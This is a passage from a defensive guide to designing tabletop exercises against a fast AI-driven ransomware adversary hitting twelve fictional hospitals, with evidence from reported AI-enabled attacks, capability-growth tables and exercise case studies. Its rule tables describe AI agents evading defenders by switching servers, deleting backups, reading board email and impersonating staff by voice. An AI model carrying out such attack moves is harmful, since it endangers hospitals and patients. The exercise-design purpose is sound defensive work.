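The GTG-1002 errors are the best evidence of how an AI attacker makes mistakes on its own. A control cell can represent them by having the adversary waste a cycle on a password that does not work. Anthropic did not publish how often the errors occurred, and they date from September 2025, so any rate in the specification is a guess. The rate should probably be lower for newer models.

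Good defences can also stop strong models. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview scanned Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, several thousand times but could not turn any of the flaws it found into an attack from outside the machine. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

An attacker that rents its AI depends on its supplier. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, although mapping the whole operation took ten days. Players can therefore disrupt an attack by contacting the AI company, if they know which company it is and the attacker has no second account. An attacker that runs a model on its own computers has no account to close. Anthropic would never see such an attacker, so all of this evidence is biased towards attackers that can be stopped this way.

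### Low, central and high settings

The low setting represents a person who uses AI as a helper. The central setting follows the best-documented real attacks, and the high setting matches or slightly exceeds the strongest test results.

| Entry | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary cycle | Half a day | 30 minutes | 5 minutes (guess) |
| Simultaneous targets | One hospital | 30 attempted, 5 entered | 200 affected through one supplier |
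| Skill | Known methods, with a person directing | An expert's working day, on a weakly defended network | Finds its own way through a well-defended network |
| Work done without humans | A person approves each move | Five approvals, none at night | No approval after launch |
| Running cost | $2,000 per exploit, from the gang's own money | About $430 per hospital | Nothing, on stolen accounts |
| What makes it fail | Half its reported successes are false (guess) | One in five is false (guess), and it stops if the AI company closes its account | Few are false (guess), and it has spare accounts |

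The low setting suits training, and the central one suits most tests of a plan. The high setting suits an exploratory exercise, or a final hour in which the control cell raises one or two entries to find where the plan stops working. The planner can also mix columns, for example to represent a gang with high reach and low skill, which would trouble a supplier with hundreds of careless customers more than it would trouble one careful hospital.

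### How soon the numbers expire

If skill doubles every *D* months, after *m* months the adversary can finish jobs 2^(*m*/*D*) times as long. The table applies this formula to the two AISI estimates and to the fastest value in AISI's February check. The last column uses 23 months, the time that the European methodology's rule of thumb gave for preparing a complex national exercise.

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 23 months |
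|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 7.3 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14 times | 30 times |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 21 times | 49 times |

At the 4.7-month doubling rate, an adversary that could finish an expert's one-hour job when planning began could finish a six-hour job a year later and a fourteen-hour job after 18 months. This increase applies only to the skill entry. The length of a job is the time a human would need, so the planner should not also divide the adversary cycle by six.

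The calculated figure may be far too low. A planner who started from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in October 2025, and who had already known the 4.7-month rate, would have forecast about 45 minutes for May 2026. By then Mythos Preview was solving the eight-hour tasks. AISI was similarly surprised. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The British minister for AI said the test had been expected to remain unsolved until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

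It may also be too high for the attackers an exercise is meant to represent. AISI says its curve is not a prediction or a law, and does not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Criminals may lag behind the best models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models up to August 2026, although it had announced Mythos Preview in April. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first.

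The rate also depends on what researchers measure. Cheng and colleagues totalled the money that models could steal in simulated attacks on financial programs. The total doubled every 0.7 months, and Mythos Preview reached $35 million. Another year at that rate would bring it to about $5 trillion. But the test has only 12 cases, and Mythos Preview had already solved them all, so growth on it has to stop whether or not models become more skilled.

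The people, places and decisions in a hospital scenario will last for two years, so planners can settle them early. They should leave the adversary's specification open until about a month before play. One named person should look for new figures from AISI, the AI companies and national cyber agencies every three months. If a real attack reaches the high setting, that setting becomes the new central one. Inherited scenarios need the same check. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

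The person checking should also ask whether a new figure is typical or a record. The Jakarta Post reported just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy, while Help Net Security reported a median of 15.4 hours, so the shorter time probably came from the fastest run. Only some changes require new injects. The hospital players won't notice if the running cost halves, but if the number of targets rises from 30 to 200, the supplier's help desk can no longer promise them an engineer by noon.

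## Running an adversary that outpaces the players and strikes many targets at once

The specification sets the adversary's speed and reach, but the control cell still needs a way to represent them while the players at the table talk at their usual pace.

### A region of twelve hospitals

This example uses a fictional region and illustrative numbers. Twelve hospitals keep their patient records with one supplier, whose engineers reach every hospital through a permanent remote connection. A ransomware gang has taken over the connection and uses it to run a copy of its AI agent at each hospital. The adversary cycle is six minutes, close to the earlier specification's high setting, which was a guess.

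The region's crisis board has a 90-minute decision cycle. A hospital takes 20 minutes to notice a problem and report it, the board takes 60 to meet and decide, and engineers take 10 to carry out the decision. The agent at each hospital makes a move every six minutes, so it makes 15 moves in that time.

Staff would not notice most of these moves. Suppose that one in ten causes an incident that a specialist team has to repair, such as a ward losing its files. Each agent makes ten moves an hour, so each hospital has one incident an hour and the region has twelve. Three regional teams deal with them. A team needs 30 minutes per incident, so together they close six an hour. The backlog is then:

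backlog = (new incidents per hour − incidents closed per hour) × hours

After four hours the queue is (12 − 6) × 4 = 24 incidents long. A hospital that reports an incident at that point waits four hours for a team, and the agent there makes another 40 moves in that time.

The number of moves per decision and the backlog measure different problems. If the gang attacked only one hospital, the three teams would easily keep up, but the board would still be deciding on information many moves old. If there were hundreds of slow agents, the board could decide in time and still have no team to send.

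### Five ways of handling time

The simplest method is to jump ahead between turns. Players make a decision at 09:00, then the facilitator announces that it is 13:00, 48 incidents have occurred and 24 are still open. RAND's Robot Insurgency jumped a week between its two turns. A jump tests the decisions players make after the damage, such as which hospital should get the next team and whether to move patients. It skips the hours in which they might have limited the damage. Players may say they would have disconnected the supplier at 09:30, and the facilitator has no good answer, because the designer decided what happened in those hours.

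The control cell can instead give the adversary several moves per turn. Each time the board makes one decision, the control cell makes fifteen moves at each hospital, or 180 in total. That is too many to write by hand, so the control cell should decide their outcomes in bulk, perhaps with dice, and report only the 18 or so incidents that result. It should put the board's decision into effect after those moves, because an agent may have left a server long before the board's order to disconnect that server arrives. This method tests whether players can stop chasing single events and choose measures that will still be useful fifteen moves later. But it relies on the planner's assumption about how long the board takes to decide, and the exercise can't show whether that assumption is wrong. A board that would need four hours to meet faces the same fifteen moves as one that would need twenty minutes.

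A continuous clock can show this. Game time runs in real time, injects arrive when they are due whether or not the players are ready, and an evaluator measures how long the board takes from the first report to the order. In a tabletop exercise, the clock hides the time needed for the work itself, because a player can disconnect a server just by saying so. The control cell should therefore delay the effect by the ten minutes that engineers would take. A morning of play also covers only a morning of the crisis, so problems that appear on the third day, such as exhausted staff, never come up. The method also needs a large control cell, because forty-eight incidents in four hours is one every five minutes, and players will call back with questions about many of them.

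Slowing game time gives players room to discuss. They might spend an hour on one six-minute cycle, working out what the agent could see, why it chose its move and which log would have revealed it. This tests whether they understand the attack and whether their rules would permit the right response. It suits engineers designing an automatic defence. But it hides the time pressure, and a group that finds the answer after fifty minutes may believe it would have found it in six. To prevent this, the facilitator can ask at the end of each cycle which person or software would have made the decision in time. Discussing the full 90 minutes at this rate would take fifteen hours, so the planner has to pick one or two cycles, such as the one in which an agent first gets from the supplier into a hospital.

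In the fifth method, players write standing orders before the attack starts. A standing order states who may do what, and on what evidence, without asking anyone. For example, players might write, "Once one hospital confirms an intruder on the supplier's connection, the duty manager may disconnect all twelve hospitals and inform the board afterwards." The control cell runs the attack against these orders at full speed while the players watch. The players then revise their orders, and the control cell runs the attack again. This method tests authority delegated in advance, which matters most when the adversary cycle is shorter than any meeting.

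An exercise that relies on standing orders doesn't show how people would improvise or, more seriously, whether they would obey the orders. It assumes, for example, that a night manager would disconnect twelve hospitals at three in the morning without hesitating. *Does practice make perfect?*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that full-scale power-system exercises reveal gaps in how people carry out even the best plans under the pressure of an event. The planner can test one order separately by calling the night manager without warning and timing the disconnection on a test system.

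The control cell should also test the orders against a false alarm. Suppose the supplier installs a faulty update and two hospitals mistake the result for an intruder. If the order then forces twelve hospitals to use paper records for a day, the players will have seen how much disruption it causes and may want to ask for stronger evidence.

Planners can combine these methods. In a half-day exercise, players could write standing orders, watch the attack run against those orders, then jump ahead to the afternoon and deal with the damage the orders allowed. Players then can't blame the damage on the designer's choices, because it followed from their own orders.

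### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets have had a machine-speed crisis that an automatic pause helped to end. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares.

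A fund manager had set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought the contracts, then sold them and passed them back and forth among themselves. This trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

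According to regulators quoted in Mother Jones (2010), an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The regulators said that selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

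No committee could have decided anything in those five seconds. The exchange had settled beforehand what would trigger the pause, how long it would last and what traders could do in the meantime. A hospital's standing order needs the same details. The order above to disconnect the supplier has a trigger but doesn't specify when the hospitals may reconnect.

The pause covered only one market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept running until 2:51, and that a second liquidity crisis, or shortage of willing buyers, began at 2:45. The second crisis was in individual shares, which the exchange's mechanism did not cover. The following month the SEC approved a rule for individual shares that, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), requires all US markets to halt trading in a stock for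 five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

Traders were also working from old information. Starting at 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes, according to ForexLive (2010). A control cell can easily reproduce this by giving players reports that were accurate twenty minutes earlier. In the fictional region, each agent would have made at least three more moves by the time players read them.

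The comparison with an attack is limited because nobody in 2010 was trying to defeat the pause. An attacker who knew what triggers hospitals' automatic disconnection could use it to shut down the region's hospitals. The pause also worked because buyers were willing to return when given a moment. A hospital attack won't stop just because a few minutes have passed, so staff need to use any pause to remove the intruder.

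### Staffing, automatic isolation and delegated authority

The control cell can use the backlog formula to show players how much each measure would help in the fictional region. Automatic isolation here means that software cuts off any machine that behaves suspiciously, without waiting for a person.

| Change | New incidents per hour | Closed per hour | Backlog after four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
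| None | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Five teams instead of three | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Six teams | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Automatic isolation ends half of the incidents | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The same, with two false alarms an hour | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| The board disconnects the supplier after 90 minutes | 12, then none | 6 | 0, after a peak of 9 |
| The duty manager disconnects the supplier after 30 minutes | 12, then none | 6 | 0, after a peak of 3 |

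Doubling the number of teams would clear the backlog only in theory, because incidents arrive in clusters and a region with no spare capacity falls behind after each cluster and never catches up. Specialists are also hard to find during an attack. If two extra teams arrive after two hours, the backlog will already be 12 and will still grow to 16 by the fourth hour.

Automatic isolation helps as much as three extra teams if it makes no mistakes. The table assumes a team needs 30 minutes to reverse each false alarm, so two false alarms an hour bring back a third of the original backlog. The formula leaves out harm to patients. A nurse may be using the machine that the software cuts off, so the inject should identify the machine and what it was being used for.

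Delegating the decision to the duty manager removes the hour in which the board meets, but reporting still takes 20 minutes and disconnection ten. Each agent therefore makes five moves instead of fifteen. If the duty manager decides, six incidents have occurred by the time the supplier is disconnected, and the teams close the three still open by the end of the first hour. If the board decides, 18 have occurred, and the teams need until the end of the third hour to close the nine still open. Both rows assume that the gang has no other way in. In both cases, disconnection also leaves all twelve hospitals without electronic records, so somebody has to decide whether that is better than the attack.

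The players should be able to challenge any of these figures. If the head of a response team objects that repairs take an hour, the control cell can immediately halve the closing rate. The backlog after four hours then rises to 36, and the board probably learns more about its staffing than it would have from the original exercise.

### The US Army's AI tabletop of April 2026

The US Army held a tabletop exercise about a machine-speed adversary without playing out the attack. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the half-day event, AI TTX 2.0, at which 14 executives from technology and cybersecurity companies met military leaders at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The independent Special Competitive Studies Project designed and moderated it. The Army's first AI tabletop, in September 2025, covered wider uses of AI.

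The Army's AI cyber wargame was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against Army networks. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said that the adversary used AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks, which adapted to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that each industry executive suggested how to handle the conflict, and officers and officials then asked questions. The organisers did not simulate the attack move by move.

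The organisers stated the adversary's speed in the premise and used none of the five methods. This takes little preparation and lets busy executives discuss remedies from the start. But the premise already included the main claim, that people would be too slow, so the participants' agreement is not evidence for it. Nobody learned how far behind Army defenders would fall or at which step.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he wrote down 19 points, none of which was a product. His main conclusion was that the Army needed a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents, which would set out how much they may do without a person as the danger grows. Pugh asked whether people should be less closely involved during a conflict than in peacetime. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that participants also discussed which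 processes the Army could eventually fully automate and how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents. The Army planned to give AI tools to two units for testing, with pilot projects of 30 to 90 days.

Many of the companies in the room sell automated defence, so the discussion unsurprisingly favoured more of it. The published accounts also come mostly from Army officials. Still, Eubank's distinction between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed is useful for any planner. In the fictional region, the board's meeting takes up two-thirds of the decision cycle, and faster software would not shorten the meeting.

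A risk continuum amounts to a set of standing orders, so the Army could test one in an exercise. The players would write one set of permissions for peacetime, another for a crisis and a third for war. The control cell would then run the same attack against each set, followed by the same false alarm. If the wartime permissions stop the attack ten minutes sooner but also cut off a logistics network that nobody had attacked, commanders can debate whether the time saved justifies the disruption.

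### Independent attacks, a shared weakness and cascades

An adversary can reach many targets in three ways, and each requires different injects. In independent attacks, it enters each organisation by a separate route, such as a stolen password at one hospital and an old server at another, so no single fix helps all twelve organisations. The control cell needs twelve different technical stories, and players have to decide where to send help first.

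An adversary can strike many targets at once through a weakness they all share. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) describes a national exercise built this way. Its scenario used misconfigured cloud services, and several industries took part, with food and agriculture affected most. The fictional region has the same design, since the gang reaches every hospital through the supplier. One decision can stop the whole attack if somebody recognises the common cause. The control cell should therefore give each hospital only part of the evidence, so that players have to compare notes to identify the cause.

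An attack on the Polish power grid in December 2025 exploited a few common weaknesses but left many sites to repair separately. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) relays an analysis by the security company Dragos, which attributed the attack with medium confidence to a Russian state-sponsored group. The attackers got in through exposed network devices and known kinds of flaws, and disrupted about 30 sites, including wind and solar farms. Nobody lost power, but some key equipment was damaged beyond repair. Securing the entry points would not have replaced that equipment, so an exercise should make players find spare parts as well as the fault. Dragos judged the attack rushed and opportunistic, so a scenario can include thirty targets without assuming an exceptionally skilled adversary.

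In a cascade, the adversary damages one organisation and the failure spreads to others it did not attack. Suppose each of the 12 hospitals normally receives 10 emergency patients an hour and can manage 14. If the attack closes three emergency departments, the other nine can cope, because they receive about 13 patients an hour each. If it closes a fourth, the remaining eight receive 15 each and start to fail as well. Players at an undamaged hospital would see more ambulances arriving but no sign of a cyberattack. The planner should calculate this threshold before play, because closing the one emergency department that crosses it changes the exercise far more than adding another computer virus.

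Cascades often spread through communications. After GridEx VI, a 2021 North American grid exercise, participants found that an attack had "severely strained" communications, which could "essentially halt" power restoration, according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*.

### Why each hospital's exercise looks manageable

If each of the twelve hospitals held its own exercise, all of them could pass. Each has one incident an hour and calls a regional team, which arrives at once and repairs it in 30 minutes. The team is busy half the time, and the evaluator reports that the hospital coped well. But together the twelve hospitals need six teams, and the region has three. The hospitals' plans are reasonable individually but rely on the same people being at several hospitals at once.

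To represent this, the control cell needs a single list of everything the hospitals share: response teams, the supplier's engineers, spare laptops, ambulances and perhaps one lawyer who understands ransom payments. The control cell crosses off each item while a hospital is using it. When the players ring at 13:00 for a team, the person playing the regional desk checks the list and replies that 24 incidents are ahead of theirs.

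A single hospital can use the list even if nobody plays the other eleven. The control cell adds eleven incidents an hour from elsewhere and lets the players discover the queue for help. It should not tell them at the start that help has run out, because hospitals in a real event would keep expecting the team's help for some time, and the evaluator will want to see when the players stop waiting.

An agreement to share staff helps only if the other party has staff to spare. ASIS International (2024) reports that an earlier GridEx led to the idea of extending mutual assistance agreements, under which electricity companies send each other crews, to cyberattacks. In the fictional region, an agreement among the twelve hospitals would add almost nothing, because the same connection exposes them all. An agreement with a region that uses another supplier would help more.

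### GridEx VIII

Few exercises test attacks on many targets at once with as many real organisations as GridEx. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), runs it every two years. According to the American Public Power Association, more than 370 organisations played GridEx VIII simultaneously on 18 and 19 November 2025, and a tabletop exercise followed on 20 November. About 250 organisations took part in 2023.

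E-ISAC supplied a common story and a master list of injects, and local planners adapted them. *Controlled chaos* (Fladhammer, 2025) describes the version run at Minnkota, an electricity cooperative in North Dakota and Minnesota. In the scenario, a hostile state called Crimsonia released malware, spread false information and coordinated physical attacks, including some by people with chainsaws. Minnkota's planners staged overlapping attacks while communications faltered. More than 100 people took part, including about 30 from the smaller cooperatives that Minnkota supplies.

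The outside organisations that players would call for help were also in the building. Theresa Allard, one of the organisers, said that in earlier years players might have said they would call the county's emergency managers without doing so, but "this time, not only did we call them – they were actually here". The regional grid operator, a neighbouring power company and an air force base took part too. Their presence lets players find out who answers and what that person can do, but it does not by itself show what happens when several utilities call the same office in one hour. Planners who copy the format should therefore add a single list of the outside help that utilities share, especially since each utility adapts its own injects.

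Smaller utilities can use a boxed version. Graham, in *GridEx VIII*, describes a package with two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber, and a slide deck for a tabletop. These suit a utility with few staff, but a utility that plays a scenario alone doesn't have to compete for help unless its planner adds that to the scenario.

The tabletop on 20 November showed that utilities lacked authority to act against drones. In the scenario, several drone attacks hit a nuclear power station and a transformer station, and the grid operators had to cut supply to many customers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*. Participants found that government agencies had issued differing guidance on drones, and NERC asked for clarity on what support the government would give companies during an attack. A NERC vice president told Utility Dive that utilities are reluctant to engage drones in flight because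 of federal restrictions and penalties. Extra repair crews would not solve this problem, and no utility could resolve it with the government during an attack. NERC published its recommendations on 2 March 2026, the American Public Power Association reports.

GridEx VIII is better evidence about striking many targets at once than about machine speed, because its adversary was a hostile state and its two main days ran in real time. Still, one of Minnkota's players, a communications specialist, said that keeping up with several scenarios at once was challenging but made the training meaningful.

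### Does an unwinnable pace teach only helplessness?

Players who lose every round may conclude that nothing they do matters, which would defeat the purpose of training them. Senior officials may also stop attending exercises that make them look foolish.

GridEx was nonetheless "purposely designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations" so that they could become more resilient, according to a NERC official quoted in CyberScoop's *‘GridEx’ offers stiff security test for an industry that welcomes the challenge*. At Minnkota, players filled in more than 80 cards with lessons, and Allard called many of the resulting tasks very achievable. The Minnkota account comes from the cooperative's own news site, but players who had learned only helplessness would probably not have written so many suggestions.

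Synack's *Dire grid hacking scenario sparked “shields up” approach to Russian threat* goes further, crediting the 2021 exercise in its headline with the industry's later readiness for Russian attacks. Executives in the exercise had to restore power without phone service during a wave of cyberattacks. The exercise may have helped, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine a few months later would have put power companies on alert anyway.

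A hard exercise usually teaches something only if the players could make a decision that changes the result. In the fictional region, the three teams can't catch up however hard they work, but a duty manager with the authority to disconnect the supplier keeps the backlog to three. Players can lose badly in the first run, write an order granting that authority, and do better in the second. If the control cell finds before play that no available decision makes a difference, it should slow the adversary or give the players more authority.

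Players can succeed without stopping the attack. They may lose the records system but keep every emergency department open, or save the one backup they can later use to restore the system. The evaluator should choose such aims beforehand and tell the players.

Sometimes the players will fail whatever orders they write, and this may be realistic. The remedy then lies outside the exercise, such as a second supplier or an offline copy of the records. The region's board needs to know this because it can pay for the remedy. Night managers, who can't, should practise against an adversary slow enough for them to see the disconnection work.

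## Letting the adversary adapt to what the players do

The agents attacking the twelve hospitals are fast and numerous, but they do not respond to the players and keep doing the same thing until somebody disconnects the supplier. A real attacker would react to the defence, so the designer has to decide how much of that reaction to represent and who or what will produce it.

### Three levels of adaptation

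The simplest adaptive adversary chooses among prepared moves. For example, if a hospital disconnects the server that a gang's AI agent is using, the agent moves to another machine for which it already has a password. The gang still plans to lock files and demand payment.

An adversary can also change its plan. If the hospitals keep restoring their files from backups, locking files earns the gang nothing, so it might copy patient records and threaten to publish them. The board then needs a lawyer and a press officer while the response teams are still repairing servers.

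An adversary that learns uses what it found out in one run in the next. If the board ends the first run by adopting the standing order to disconnect the supplier, the gang could start the second run by leaving obvious traces at one small hospital, so that the duty manager, following the order, takes the whole region offline.

The adversary needs only a list of moves to choose among them. It needs an aim if it is to change its plan, so that the control cell can tell when the plan is failing. To learn from the players, it needs a record of their earlier actions, and the planner should ask whether a real attacker could have had one. Criminals would not have seen earlier exercises, but they may have attacked another region with similar rules.

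Designers can produce this behaviour by five means:

| Means | Chooses among prepared moves | Changes its plan | Learns between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No | No | Only if the designer rewrites it |
| Branching script | At the points the designer foresaw | Only along branches already written | Only if the designer rewrites it |
| Decision rules | Yes | Only where a rule provides for it | If the control cell adds rules |
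| Human red cell in free play | Yes | Yes | If the same people return |
| Matrix game, settled by argument | Yes | Yes | If the same people return |

### Why branching scripts fail

A branching script gives the adversary a prepared reply to each choice the players might make. If the players have four options at each of six decision points, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 paths through the exercise. The designer has to write a result for every option at every branch, for a total of 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 entries. Any one team will see six of them. At 15 minutes per entry, the writing would take 1,365 hours, or 39 weeks of full-time work.

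Writers therefore prune the tree to the responses they expect. Two options at each point give only 64 paths and 126 entries, which one person could write in a week. But if those two options cover what 80% of teams would do at any given point, the chance that a team stays within the script at all six points is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so nearly three-quarters of teams will do something the writer left out.

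The organisers then usually bring the players back to the script. Riecker, in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, writes that he most often intervenes by improvising contingency injects that "help steer them down the right path". A scripted exercise therefore works worst for teams that have thought of something new.

A tree is more useful as a map for plotting the adversary's moves. An earlier volume of the HSEEP doctrine, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2005), covers exercises in preventing terrorist attacks and seems never to have been finished. It has planners draw an "attack tree" of the adversary's options at each decision point and mark the path they expect. During play, the attackers adapt to the defenders, and the organisers plot the attackers' actual path on the tree. Comparing the expected and actual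 paths afterwards shows where the defenders forced the attackers to change their plans. One controller also checks every unscripted inject against a list of fixed facts, such as who the attackers are and what they have already done, so that it does not contradict the scenario.

### Decision rules for the hospital region

Decision rules avoid the multiplication of paths because they depend on the present situation. If an agent has lost its server, the same rule applies whether the hospital disconnected it at nine or at eleven, and whatever the board did earlier. A short table can therefore cover a whole morning. In this one, the delays follow from the six-minute adversary cycle, except where the gang itself has to decide:

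| Trigger | What the adversary can see | New action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital disconnects one server | The server stops answering | The agent moves to another machine for which it has a password | 6 minutes |
| A hospital changes its staff passwords | The stolen passwords fail | The agent creates a new account through the supplier's connection | 12 minutes |
| A hospital restores files from a backup | Locked files open again | Agents at all twelve hospitals look for backups and delete any they can reach | 12 minutes |
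| The board discusses its plan by email | The messages, if an agent has entered the mail server | The agents leave the machines that the messages name | 6 minutes |
| The board switches to telephones and paper | Less email than usual | None | None |
| The duty manager disconnects the supplier everywhere | All twelve agents stop answering | The gang threatens to publish the records it has copied | 2 hours |

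Members of the control cell hear everything the players say, so without the second column they might have an agent dodge a measure it had no way of noticing. The column also rewards players who think about what they are revealing and, for example, stop using email.

How long each action takes matters as much as the action itself. Engineers need ten minutes to disconnect a server, but an agent needs only six to move to another, so players who chase it from server to server never catch it.

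The control cell needs two more instructions. If several triggers occur in the same cycle, the agent responds to the one highest in the table. If no rule fits, a member of the control cell picks the move that best serves the gang's aim and records it as a new rule. These additions let the adversary learn with little extra work, and after a few runs it will be harder to beat.

Players can work out the rules the agents follow. A team that notices the agents attacking every backup can leave a false one as bait. The trick should work once, since real attack software may be just as predictable. If it works five times, the players are no longer facing an adaptive adversary.

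### Human red cells in free play

A human red cell can change its plan without waiting for anyone to write a rule. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment with more than 13,500 service members, according to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing force. His own account, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), explains that he expected the Americans to intercept electronic messages. He therefore sent the most sensitive ones by courier, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Exercise staff had assumed that once the Americans destroyed his network, he would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which they could intercept. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed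 U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts that he also struck first, partly from commercial ships, and defeated the simulated naval battle group in ten minutes. Days later the exercise director began giving orders to the opposing force himself, and Van Riper complained that the Americans no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy.

A red cell playing an AI adversary has to move at machine speed, which Van Riper did not. The agents in the region together make 120 moves an hour. Someone who thinks for five minutes about each move makes twelve an hour, so the red cell would need ten people working without a break and coordinating with each other. Over four hours they would have to make 480 moves, and they would probably tire well before the end and start repeating whatever had worked.

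If the hospitals lend their own staff to the red cell, those people will also know which manager never answers the phone and which backup failed last month. They may use knowledge that no foreign gang would have, or avoid a weakness that would embarrass a colleague. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security has its red team plan from public information only, and one official handles contact between the team and the exercise planners. A planner can apply the same limit by keeping a folder of what the adversary could plausibly know and adding to it whenever an agent gets into a new system.

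Recruiting outsiders brings other difficulties. Kasak (2024) presented lessons from Locked Shields 2013 for NATO's cyber defence centre, among them that the red team needed better training and that its members needed to know each other's skills. He asked whether anyone wanted to help form a more permanent team that could serve several exercises.

The sensible compromise is to divide the work between people and a rule table. Two or three people review the gang's plan every half hour and decide, for example, to stop locking files and start copying records. The rule table determines the individual moves. Software can take over more of the red cell's work, either as a language model in a tabletop exercise or as a trained attack agent on a live network, but each has its own problems.

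### Matrix games

A red cell will eventually try something the organisers have no rule for. A matrix game settles such moves by argument. OpAnalytics credits the format to Chris Engle, who developed it in the early 1990s as an alternative to games with many rules. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook*, a player proposes an action and gives several specific reasons why it should succeed, and the other players may give reasons why it should not. In *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, Turnitsa (2016) describes how an umpire then estimates the chance of success and someone rolls dice.

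Suppose the person playing the gang wants its agent to phone a night nurse in the voice of the head of IT and ask her to reconnect a server. He argues that the agent has recordings of the voice, that the nurse is busy, and that staff have been taking odd instructions all evening. The head of IT replies that nurses don't have keys to the server room. The umpire decides that the call works on a roll of six, since the nurse might fetch a porter who has them. The format suits novel threats because nobody has to foresee a move like this call.

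The result of a matrix game depends heavily on who takes part. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, often uses matrix games but sets out their faults in *Beyond the Matrix* (2023). Games drift towards subjects that the players know well, and the most senior or expert person can dominate. Umpires may judge similar actions differently from one game to the next, or within a single game. With an AI adversary, there may be nobody at the table who knows what an agent can do, and the group then accepts the most confident guess. A planner can reduce this risk by inviting someone who has built or tested agents and asking that person to speak first on whether a move is technically possible.

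### When the umpire becomes the slowest part

If an umpire needs two minutes to rule on a move, ruling on all 120 moves that the agents make in an hour would take four hours. If the game clock stops for each ruling, the adversary moves at the umpire's pace, and the players never experience the speed that the designer wanted to represent. If the clock keeps running, the players have to make decisions before anyone knows what has happened.

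Changing the method of adjudication can save time. Turnitsa rates fixed rules as fast, if the organisers can enter the data and read the results quickly, and expert judgement as slow and laborious. Letting experts overrule the fixed rules can be slower still, because the umpires have to both think and enter data into the system. In a matrix game, all the participants spend time on the ruling.

Organisers can agree on each action's odds of success before play. Dstl did this in its game Contested, in which players choose from a long list of actions. A booklet lists each action's possible effects and its chance of success. The designers had time to get the odds reviewed and playtested, and people without wargaming expertise can run the game. Players keep much of their freedom to choose, and the umpire does not have to invent results on the spot.

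For the hospital region, the organisers might agree that an agent looking for backups has a 25% chance of deleting those connected to the network, and no chance of deleting those kept offline. If all twelve hospitals keep theirs connected, an average of three will lose them. The control cell could announce three losses, or a spreadsheet could draw a random number for each hospital. The random draw is better because it sometimes produces much worse results than the average, with at least six hospitals losing their backups in about one run in eighteen. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that moving results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

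A computer simulation goes further by tracking every server, password and backup and working out the effect of each move. It can handle hundreds of moves without delaying anyone. But someone still has to supply the odds, and for AI attacks there is little to base them on. Mouat (2025) lists cyber, along with morale and deeply held beliefs, among matters that are hard to quantify. Downes-Martin (2013) argues more generally in *Adjudication* that the usual methods become unreliable on novel problems for which there is little experience or data.

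The 25% above is a guess. The planner can test how much it matters by running the same attack at 10% and at 50%. If the board's best decision is to take the backups offline in both cases, the exact figure is unimportant. If the best decision changes, the figure is worth measuring on a test system.

With the odds settled, umpires can concentrate on the few moves that the table does not cover. The control cell should have someone else choose what the agents try. Downes-Martin considers it a mistake to treat adjudicators as impartial, because they are in effect dominant players. Someone who decides both what the agents try and whether it works can defeat any team without meaning to.

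### Adaptation and fairness

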